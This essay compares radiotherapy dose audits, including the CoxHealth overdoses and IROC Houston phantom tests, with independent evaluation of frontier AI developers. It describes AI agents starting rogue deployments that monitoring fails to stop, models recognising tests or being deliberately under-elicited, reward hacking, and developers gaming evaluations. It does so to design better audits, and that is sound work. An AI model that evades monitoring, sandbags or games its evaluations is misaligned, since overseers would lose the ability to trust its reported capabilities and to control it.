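In 2004 CoxHealth, a hospital group in Springfield, Missouri, started using a stereotactic system, which aims high doses at small tumours, many of them in the brain, through very narrow beams. A narrow beam delivers less dose per monitor unit than a wide one. Physicists express the difference as an output factor, the dose per monitor unit in the narrow field divided by the dose per monitor unit in the reference field. The machine setting is then:

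monitor units = prescribed dose ÷ (beam output × output factor)

*Quality and safety considerations in stereotactic radiosurgery and stereotactic body radiation therapy* (Solberg, Balter et al., 2012) explains why output factors are hard to measure in small fields. In fields less than about 1 cm in diameter, more electrons escape from the middle of the beam than arrive from its sides, so the factor drops steeply as the field shrinks. The detector also has to be small, because a chamber wider than the beam averages the strong centre with the weak edges and reads too low.

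Suppose the true output factor for a small field is 0.60, but an oversized chamber gives 0.40 (both numbers are invented). If the beam delivers 1 Gy per 100 monitor units in the reference field, a patient who needs 10 Gy in the small field should get 1,667 monitor units. Using 0.40, the planner sets 2,500 instead, and the patient gets 15 Gy.

Something like this probably happened in Springfield. CoxHealth (2010) said it believed its chief physicist had chosen the wrong chamber for the original measurements. It did not say what was wrong with the chamber, but the error affected patients treated with very small fields, so the chamber was almost certainly too big. Of the 152 patients treated with the system, 76 received too much radiation, on average about 50% more than prescribed.

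The hospital did not notice the error for five years. Staff checked the machine periodically but found no problem because they used the same tool as the physicist, according to the Southeast Missourian. They also saw no symptoms of overexposure. In September 2009 a second physicist received training on the system, which led the hospital to question the original figures. The hospital repeated the measurements but needed outside physicists to settle the factors for fields of 1.1 cm or less. The hospital's account mentions no earlier outside check of the system.

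CoxHealth said the error did not affect its ordinary radiotherapy. If so, the machine would probably have passed a mailed audit every year.

Solberg and colleagues describe similar errors in Toulouse, France, which affected 145 patients in 2006 and 2007. Among 32 patients with a benign tumour of the hearing nerve, an estimated 31% developed damage to a nerve in the face within a year. But 33 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain had no observed harm from the treatment, despite an average overdose of 61%. The lack of symptoms at CoxHealth was therefore weak evidence that its doses were right.

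The case at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, which affected 77 patients in 2004 and 2005, seems to have been different. Solberg and colleagues call it a calibration error on a machine used for the same kind of treatment. If the mistake was in the basic calibration, a mailed dosimeter could have revealed it, but only a check before the first treatment would have protected all 77.

Solberg and colleagues recommend that hospitals get an independent check of both the calibration and the small-field measurements. For the small fields, a hospital can compare its numbers with published data or with data from similar machines. This takes little effort and would easily expose a 50% error, but not an error that everyone shares. In 1998 the manufacturer of a device that treats brain tumours with gamma rays raised the output factor for its narrowest beam from 0.80 to 0.87. Hospitals that had relied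 on the old value had been giving about 9% too much radiation through that beam, and comparing their numbers with one another would not have revealed the error.

### A phantom treated like a patient

IROC Houston uses different audits to check different parts of the dose calculation. Mailed dosimeters test the reference calibration. Visits and reviews of patient charts test the corrections for field size, depth and accessories in the beam. Body-shaped phantoms test the dose that reaches the tumour.

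The head-and-neck phantom contains two targets, 4 cm and 2 cm in diameter, and a stand-in for the spinal cord. TLDs inside it measure the dose at a few points, and film records the dose pattern around them. The hospital scans the phantom, plans a treatment, delivers it and mails the phantom back. The treatment is intensity-modulated, meaning metal leaves move in and out of the beam to fit the dose to the targets and spare the cord. An error in the scan, the data transfer, the planning software or the leaves can show up in the final dose.

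Between 2001 and 2011, the centre analysed 1,139 irradiations of this phantom by 763 institutions. An irradiation passed if the dose was within 7% of the plan and its pattern within 4 mm. Ibbott and colleagues report that 82% passed. In those years only 5–6% of US beams failed Houston's mailed audit, which had a stricter limit on dose. Many hospitals could evidently calibrate a beam but not deliver a complicated treatment accurately.

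| Phantom | Years | Irradiations | Limits (dose, distance) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, X-rays | 2001 | – | 7%, 4 mm | About 69% |
| Head and neck, X-rays | 2001–2011 | 1,139 | 7%, 4 mm | 82% |
| The same results, stricter limit | 2001–2011 | 1,139 | 5%, 4 mm | 69% |
| Brain, protons | 2009–2024 | 58 | 5%, 3 mm | 97% |
| Head and neck, protons | 2009–2024 | 65 | 7%, 4 mm | 91% |
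| Liver, protons | 2009–2024 | 76 | 7%, 4 mm | 57% |

The proton figures come from *Trends and Challenges*, a 2026 review of Houston's phantom audits at 57 proton centres. They include repeats after a failure, so they aren't the share of centres that passed at the first attempt. The lung phantom's pass rate was 63%, almost as low as the liver phantom's. Lungs and livers move as a patient breathes, which makes them harder to treat than a brain. A hospital that passes with one phantom may therefore fail with another.

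For X-rays, the head-and-neck pass rate had reached 91% by about 2013 and then levelled off. *Characterizing the interplay of treatment parameters and complexity* (2023) found an average pass rate of 92% in 1,542 irradiations from 2012 to 2020, with no significant improvement over time. Hospitals' plans became more complex over the same period, and complex plans were more likely to fail, so hospitals may still have been improving.

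Phantoms can also expose a weakness in a product that many hospitals use. Ibbott and colleagues report pass rates of about 75% with one common planning program and 88% with another. They believe the first program had trouble modelling the edge of the beam at the rounded ends of the collimator leaves. A single hospital would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

### The hospital's own check

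Before an intensity-modulated treatment, a hospital usually delivers the plan to a detector and compares the result with what its software predicted. This check can miss problems that an outside phantom reveals. Ibbott and colleagues describe 113 institutions that all passed a planning exercise and their own measurements of the resulting plans, but 20 of them then failed the phantom test.

Physicists at the Houston centre examined this more systematically by comparing the results of 855 irradiations of the head-and-neck phantom, made between 2003 and 2013, with the results of each hospital's own check, done in its usual way. The hospitals' checks flagged between 2% and 18% of the failing phantoms as unacceptable, depending on how the physicists interpreted the hospitals' results. This share, the sensitivity of the checks, ranged from 3% to 54% for individual types of check. No pass mark caught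 most of the failures without also rejecting many good plans.

A failed phantom doesn't always mean a bad plan. Someone may have placed the phantom badly on the day, which the hospital's earlier check could not have predicted. Kry's later comparison of 337 cases, *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, suggests that bad placement wasn't the main reason hospitals' checks missed failures. Of the 18 phantoms that failed, the hospitals' measurements had flagged only one, a sensitivity of 6%, while an independent recalculation flagged 13, a sensitivity of 72%.

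The recalculation used the hospital's plan, separate software and a generic model of that class of machine. It can't detect a badly placed phantom, so most of the 18 failures probably came from the hospital's dose calculation. The recalculation scored only 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though the hospitals' measurements scored lower, at 0.60.

The hospitals' measurements of their own machines caught one of the 18 failures, while an outsider using a generic model caught 13. Eighteen is a small number, but that gap is too large to be luck. Good internal checks would likewise be a poor reason for an AI developer to skip an outside test of the whole system, because a simple independent method may find errors that a more careful internal check misses.

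### What phantoms miss

A machine could in principle pass with a phantom and fail with patients, because the doses differ. Houston's phantoms get about 6 Gy in one session, while a head-and-neck patient typically gets 2 Gy and a spine patient 8 Gy to well over 20 Gy. The collimator leaves that shape the beam have to move faster for a small dose, which makes them less accurate.

Edward, Pollard-Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, tested this by delivering the same plans at different doses. On an older machine, leaf errors were 17% larger at 2 Gy than at 6.6 Gy, but the accuracy of the dose changed by no more than 1%. When they deliberately moved whole banks of leaves by 2 mm, the dose to the target changed by up to 8%, and detectors in the phantoms registered changes close to those predicted. This is good evidence that the artificial dose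 doesn't spoil the test, though both machines were well maintained and belonged to one hospital, so older or neglected ones may do worse.

A phantom test can also leave out part of the treatment. The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) describes a clinic whose independent phantom test was done without the baseplate and accessories it used with patients. The clinic's software miscalculated the dose when these were present, so the test missed an error of about 15%. A different physicist found the error later, after recalculating the dose without the baseplate and accessories.

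### Visits and reviews of the whole department

On a visit, Houston's physicists measure the beams in small fields and at different depths as well as under reference conditions. They also check the machine's mechanical alignment and read the hospital's quality records. *Radiation Therapy Deficiencies Identified During On-Site Dosimetry Visits* (Kry, Dromgoole and colleagues, 2017) covers visits to 409 institutions between 2000 and 2014. At 82% of them, the quality programme fell short of professional guidance.

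That figure doesn't mean that any patient got the wrong dose, because a hospital could fall short by not keeping a record or by skipping a monthly test. Ibbott and colleagues say the hospital's own procedures and measurements justified some departures from the guidance, but that more often the hospital had overlooked something or let its programme lapse.

The dose measurements are more worrying. At 59% of the institutions, an output factor for a small field was off by at least 3%. CoxHealth got the same kind of number wrong, though its error was much larger than most of these. *Common Errors and Deficiencies in Radiation Oncology Practice* (2015), an earlier summary of the same visits, reports that 20 institutions had an error of more than 10% in some measurement and five had one of more than 20%.

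Chart reviews find different mistakes. Between 2004 and 2008, Houston recalculated the doses of 1,506 patients in clinical trials and found errors in 39% of the charts. About 1% had an error that would affect every patient treated in the same way, and 11% had one that affected only that patient. In the other 27%, the hospital had given the correct treatment but reported it to the trial incorrectly. An auditor of AI evaluations could easily make a similar check by comparing the numbers in a system card with the developer's logs.

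The broadest audits cover a whole department, including its staffing, training and procedures. The IAEA published guidelines for them in 2007 under the name QUATRO. These audits can look for errors and examine why they went unnoticed. At CoxHealth, for example, an auditor could have asked who had checked the chief physicist's measurements, and with what instrument.

### The same steps for AI

An outside assessment of an AI model could widen in the same way.

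| Radiotherapy | AI | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mailed dosimeter in the reference field | Re-run under the developer's settings | Problems that appear only under other settings |
| Measurements in other fields and at other depths | Re-runs with other prompts, tools, scaffolds and languages | Problems in how the parts work together |
| Phantom scanned, planned and treated like a patient | Test of the product as customers get it, with its safeguards | Uses that the test doesn't imitate |
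| Review of the whole department | Review of the whole company | Whatever staff hide or don't know |

The narrower tests are still needed alongside the broader ones, partly because errors can cancel. If a hospital's output is 4% too high and a planning error lowers the dose by 4%, the phantom gets nearly the right dose and the hospital passes. In AI, a product with a good filter can pass even though the model behind it could help someone build a weapon. The result would be correct for customers as long as the filter worked, but it would be weak evidence of what someone could do by stealing the model and running it without the filter. An evaluator also needs the model's score without safeguards.

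A test of the product also has to include everything customers get. An evaluator who tested a coding agent without its usual tools and memory would repeat the mistake with the baseplate.

Houston does the broader audits much less often. It checks more than 16,000 beams a year by mail, but in 2012–2020 it analysed only about 170 head-and-neck phantoms for X-rays a year, and its visits covered fewer than 30 institutions a year. With more than 2,000 institutions to monitor, it could hardly do the broader audits as often as the mailed checks. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so auditors could review each one in depth. Access and expertise are more likely to limit these reviews than the number of developers.

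### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine all the relevant systems, processes and risks. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

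In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best existing practice had achieved and recommended it as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced developers to soon reach level 2, which uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers its risks more broadly. They judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

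They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. Judging CoxHealth's stereotactic treatments by a pass in the 10 cm field would have been such an error. In their view, the risk from a frontier AI company comes from its software, hardware and decision-making, and a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

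The assurance levels combine how much an auditor examines with how little the auditor takes on trust. Radiotherapy auditors keep these two more separate. Even if a company gave an auditor complete access and hid nothing, the auditor could still reach a wrong conclusion by using an unsuitable test. CoxHealth's physicist apparently made an honest mistake, so ruling out deception would not have helped the patients. It would be useful to report the extent of the examination and the reliance on trust separately, for example by giving the assurance level along with a list of the conditions the auditor tested.

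### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is among the closest AI equivalents to a departmental review. It covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Re-running published evaluations couldn't have answered this, because the answer depends partly on how each company uses and monitors its agents.

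Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own evaluations and combined the results with this information, system cards, a separate exercise that embedded a tester in a company, and other published work. It then wrote a private report for each company, and a public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

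METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The assessment applies to the companies during one month, not to a particular model, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

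An invented example shows why all three matter. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and are able to cause harm in any of them. They try in one task in 10,000, and monitoring stops 99% of the attempts. The expected number of successful attempts per day is:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1

If the company turned off the monitoring, the number would rise to 100. A re-run of a capability test would give the same score before and after that change, because the test measures only the means.

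### A correct score for the wrong thing

The chamber at CoxHealth may have been working properly but too big for the job. In that case, it correctly measured the average dose over its own volume, but the planners needed the dose at the centre of a narrow beam.

Safety evaluations can fail in the same way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect the "construct validity" of their evaluations (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) and their "ecological validity" (whether the result also holds in real use).

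A developer might use a set of written questions about viruses to assess the danger of biological attacks. For an attack to happen, someone has to want to carry it out, get useful advice, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught. The questions measure part of one step. A model might answer them better than most experts but be little help to a beginner who struggles with handling cells, while a model with a lower score might be very good at working out why an experiment failed. The score can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and an outsider who re-ran the test perfectly would not find out which.

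The same problem affects tests of good behaviour. A model that refuses 99% of openly harmful requests may still help someone who splits a harmful project into twenty innocent-looking questions. The 99% score would be accurate for openly harmful requests but misleading as a measure of the model's resistance to misuse.

Radiotherapy auditors have clinical data showing that beam output matters for patients, and some direct evidence for the broader checks. Ibbott and colleagues cite a trial of a head-and-neck cancer drug in which departures from the protocol had a bigger effect than the drug did. Hospitals that followed the protocol may also have been better in other ways, so the departures may not have caused all of the difference.

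AI evaluators could collect similar evidence without waiting for an attack. They could give beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills, let some of them use a model, and measure how much it helped. Repeating this with several models could show whether those with higher scores on the written questions helped more. Such trials would be slow and expensive, but evaluators wouldn't need one for every new model. They would need one for each important test, and another whenever models or the ways people use them had changed a lot.

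Until that evidence exists, developers should describe their results narrowly. A re-run can confirm or refute the claim that "the model scored 0.58 on written questions about virology", but not the claim that "the model poses a low biological risk", even if the developer bases both on the same score.

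## Who takes part, and whether they can be trusted to

The seventh condition of the argument from analogy is that those being checked take part in good faith. A mailed audit depends on this almost completely, because hospital staff know that the dosimeter belongs to an auditor and irradiate it themselves with nobody watching. This works because a hospital has very little to gain by cheating, but an AI developer could have a lot to gain.

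### Why a hospital would hardly bother to cheat

Faking a pass would be easy, because the capsule records only the dose and not which machine delivered it. A physicist could irradiate the capsule on a machine known to be accurate and write the name of the suspect machine on the data sheet.

But to cheat, the physicist would first have to know that the beam's output was wrong. Suppose a hospital believes that its beam delivers 1.00 Gy per 100 monitor units, but it actually delivers 0.94 Gy. An honest physicist sets 200 monitor units, the capsule gets 1.88 Gy, and the beam fails the audit. A dishonest physicist would have to set 213 monitor units to give the capsule 2.00 Gy, and only someone who knows the true output can work that out. That person could correct the error just as easily by entering 0.94 in the planning software, and every later patient would get the right dose.

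There are two exceptions, and a mailed audit offers little protection in either. A hospital that discovers an old error might correct it quietly without telling the patients it has already treated, and the next audit would find nothing because the beam would be right by then. A worn-out machine is also a harder case than a wrong number, since repairs cost money.

An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model has to do more than change a number. It may have to delay the release, build new safeguards or train the model again, and a rival may get ahead in the meantime. Hiding the problem is much easier than solving it, at least until something goes wrong. This difference in incentives matters more for the analogy than any difference in honesty between physicists and AI researchers.

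### Who pays, who sees the result and who can act

The IAEA's audits are free, voluntary and confidential, and a hospital that fails gets help. A physicist with no colleague to check the calibration has good reason to take part.

Houston's audits are a condition of taking part in American cancer trials. According to Ibbott and colleagues, nearly 70% of US radiotherapy centres take part in these trials to some degree. The trials give a centre's patients access to new treatments and its doctors a role in research.

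The US National Cancer Institute funds the Houston centre through grants, so the hospitals do not pay their own auditor. The Institute also funds the trials, so it has good reason to want accurate audits.

Neither programme has much power over a hospital that fails an audit. Ibbott and colleagues stress that patient safety remains the hospital's responsibility, not the trial group's. The group can stop a hospital from enrolling patients in its trial, but it can't order the hospital to switch off a machine. According to Kry and colleagues, even the repeat audit in voluntary programmes depends on the hospital recognising that it is good practice.

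| | IAEA | IROC Houston | Outside evaluators of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why take part | Free help | Access to cancer trials | Reputation, public pledges and some legal pressure |
| Who pays | The IAEA | Mainly the National Cancer Institute | Varies, and some evaluators work unpaid |
| Who sees a bad result | The hospital, in confidence | The hospital and the trial organisers | The developer, then the public, often with redactions |
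| Who can act on it | The hospital | The hospital, and trial organisers can exclude it | Mostly the developer |

The arrangement in the last column is the weakest of the three. A hospital that gets a bad result in confidence usually wants to correct the problem, but an AI developer may not. The main source of pressure is then publication, over which developers also have a good deal of control.

### How a developer could get the result it wants

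Training a model on the test is a well-known way to cheat. It makes the model look safer than it is when the test measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. But on a test of dangerous abilities, it raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous. A dishonest developer would therefore be more likely to train the model to fail the specific questions on that test, or to put little effort into drawing out its abilities.

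Another option is to repeat a test and report the most convenient run. With 500 tasks, a success rate of 30% and the split of variance used earlier, variation in the model's answers gives a single run's score a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The lowest of ten runs would be about 2.6 points below the average. That difference is too small to hide a serious danger, but enough to bring a borderline score under a threshold.

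The developer could also choose a lenient evaluator. Suppose that four evaluators would each, independently, have a 70% chance of reporting a certain problem. The chance that at least one of them would miss it is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

A developer that could see all four draft reports before picking one to publish would usually find a favourable one. In practice it would have to guess from the evaluators' past work who would report favourably. Choosing this way is less reliable but easier to defend.

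Some of this can happen without anyone lying. If a team looks for bugs whenever a score is alarming but accepts reassuring scores without checking, its published results will make the model look safer than it is.

Developers usually give outsiders access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

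### What a mailed AI evaluation could look like

An auditor could mail an AI developer a test much as the IAEA mails a capsule. The procedure below is a sketch that combines separate existing methods.

1. The developer publishes its score, the conditions of the test and a fingerprint of the model. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from all the numbers that make up the model. Changing even one of those numbers changes the fingerprint.
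2. The auditor prepares new tasks of the same type and difficulty as the developer's, and encrypts them. The package also contains the scaffold, the settings and a few tasks that the developer has already used, as a control.
3. The developer loads its model and the sealed package onto a protected computer on its own premises. The computer reports the fingerprints of the model and the software. If they match, the auditor sends the key that unlocks the tasks inside the protected computer.
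4. The model does the tasks. The computer encrypts the answers so that only the auditor can read them, and logs how many runs took place.
5. The auditor grades the answers and compares the score with the developer's, using a limit that both sides agreed beforehand.
6. If the scores disagree, the two sides follow up in stages, starting with the settings and the logs.

To make the two sets of tasks comparable, an independent group could write 1,000 tasks and randomly assign 500 to the developer and 500 to the auditor. If the model's true success rate were 30%, chance could explain a gap of up to 5.7 points between their results. A much larger gap would suggest that the developer had made a mistake or had tuned the model to the tasks it was given.

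This design would improve on the mailed dosimeter by requiring the developer to prove which model was tested. In a mailed audit, the hospital can choose which machine to use on the dosimeter, and the auditor has to trust the hospital's report of which one it used.

It would also protect both sides' secrets, because the model would never leave the developer's building and the developer would never see the tasks. Evaluators wouldn't need to read internal documents or source code, so the developer would have few grounds for redacting the result.

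Like any re-run, this one could miss weak elicitation or a model that recognises tests. The developer would also know about the audit and might prepare a well-behaved version of the model for it. The fingerprint guards against this only if somebody can check that the developer later gives customers the same model.

Unlike a dosimetry auditor, an AI auditor can test a product already on sale without telling the developer, by opening an ordinary account. This works only for the public version with its safeguards on, and the developer's terms of use may forbid it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith testers from legal action if they follow established good practice. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California adopt similar protection.

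### Keeping the test secret and proving which model took it

A private test set is the simplest of these protections and already exists. One partial example is Epoch AI's set of 50 mathematics problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the answers. The protection weakens with use, because when an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could keep them. An evaluator who wants to be certain can use the questions only once, just as a capsule of thermoluminescent powder can be read only once. Replacing them is expensive, because good questions in virology or hacking take experts a long time to write.

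Protected hardware could let an evaluator reuse the questions. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software running inside. The manufacturer builds the signing key into the chip, so an outsider can check that the statement came from a genuine chip.

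*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run AI safety benchmarks on this hardware. The auditor and the developer load the model, the test program and the data into the protected area. The program runs the benchmark, and the hardware certifies the result, which is then published in a public register. Users can later check that the model they are using is one that passed. A prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, which shows that the method can work. But anyone can download Llama 3.1, so the test put no trade secrets at risk. The developer of a leading model would have to load a far more valuable model, probably spread over many chips.

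The main weakness is that the developer owns the computer. Researchers have defeated protections of this kind by attaching devices to a computer's memory, and a developer could do the same in its own building without anyone noticing. An auditor could reduce the risk by inspecting and sealing the machine, or by putting it in a building that neither side controls. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

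A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on trusting any hardware. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short piece of data that shows a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it, in this case the model's weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

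*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the prototype's overhead as 70 to 95 times. If that applied in full to the cheaper of ARC Prize's two runs of GPT-6 Astra, the run would cost between $1.3 million and $1.8 million instead of $19,000.

An auditor could avoid most of this cost by spot-checking. The developer would first commit to all 500 answers, and the auditor would then pick 30 at random and demand proofs for those. If a different model had produced 10% of the answers, the chance of catching at least one of them would be:

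1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

Proving 30 answers out of 500 would take roughly four to six times as much computation as the original run. The check would usually miss a developer that had replaced only one answer, but one answer changes the score by just 0.2 points. The two sides would also have to fix the random numbers used to generate the answers. Otherwise, the developer could produce several answers to each question and prove only the one it liked best.

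| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The developer has not trained the model on these tasks | Writing new tasks | Which model answered, and whether the developer trained it on similar tasks |
| Protected hardware | A certain model and test program produced the result | Suitable chips and secure premises | Tampering by the owner, and trust in the manufacturer |
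| Cryptographic proof | A certain model produced the answer | 70 to 95 times overhead | What the scaffold and tools did, and whether the developer uses this model elsewhere |

None of these methods can show that a test is any good. They also help little with models a company uses internally, because no customer receives responses whose origin an outsider could check.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

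In the newest arrangements, developers let evaluators into their offices, where they can get answers to questions that they could not settle with a mailed test. But the developer then has to decide how much the evaluators may publish.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

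METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

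That is a legitimate reason, and publishing such details could worsen the race between developers. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR did have the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

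Redaction doesn't always cause this much trouble. In its earlier report on four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the full text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. This is a good safeguard because someone outside the company has at least read the redacted passages.

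OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
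- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for six weeks.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Transluce's task comes closest to checking a developer's reported tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine how well the evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the intended task). This is more like reviewing a hospital's calibration method than measuring its beam a second time.

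Goodfire looks less like an auditor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company that OpenAI might buy is still awkwardly placed to audit OpenAI impartially.

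The publication terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI are fairly similar on paper.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to what the agreed questions need |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Apollo Research publishes two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
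| What the evaluator can say about redactions | That Anthropic made them, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule protects the company if a remark is misunderstood. It could also keep out the information an evaluator most needs, such as an engineer's private view that a monitoring system doesn't work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement.

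Critics think OpenAI has not kept its promise to outside researchers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said they would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme and thinks the four assessors are good choices. The criticism seems fair, given what Altman promised. Whether narrow access is enough depends on the question. An evaluator can check a reported score without reading the company's internal messages, as long as it has the right model, the settings and the freedom to publish, but it probably needs those messages to judge whether agents could escape the company's control.

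Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A mailed test would have the same limitation unless the auditor could send it at any point in training.

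Outside review has already led a developer to revise its claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger from models that automate research. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes to the public report, and promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. This closely resembles the follow-up after a failed dosimetry audit, though it concerned a written argument instead of a number. Publishing both versions was a good decision because readers can compare them to see what the developer's response changed.

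### What the companies' own policies promise

An agreement with one evaluator can end, so developers' general commitments also matter. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

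Several of the criteria concern outside checks.

| Criterion | Best scores | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders repeat tests of dangerous abilities | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | No higher than 25% |
| Outsiders repeat tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | 0–10% |
| Outsiders help to design or vet the tests of abilities | No company above 25% | – |
| Outside audits and reviews | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | 25% or less among those described |
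| No interference with outsiders' findings | All twelve 0% | – |

Even the best scores for repeating tests reflect promises that leave companies discretion. OpenAI commits to outside testing of its safeguards if it considers this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available." The high scores for audits also reflect limited promises. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promises a review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked, so a company could pass such a review even if every score it published were wrong.

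The zeros in the last row mean that no framework promised to let outsiders write and publish their reports without suppression. Anthropic's later agreement with METR partly provides this, since the company gave up its veto but kept the right to redact.

Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in the documents, not what the companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company may do more than its framework requires, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since done. But a published promise is harder to drop quietly than an informal practice, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

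### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. On outside testing, the law mainly requires disclosure. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when the developer releases a new frontier model, it must report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators would have to report that, but apparently would not break the law just by not using them.

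In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that combined published safety plans with annual third-party audits. The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 largely follows California's approach and does not require such an audit. It takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union comes closest to requiring independent tests. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could become a large loophole while evaluators are scarce. The Act also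 allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate models itself.

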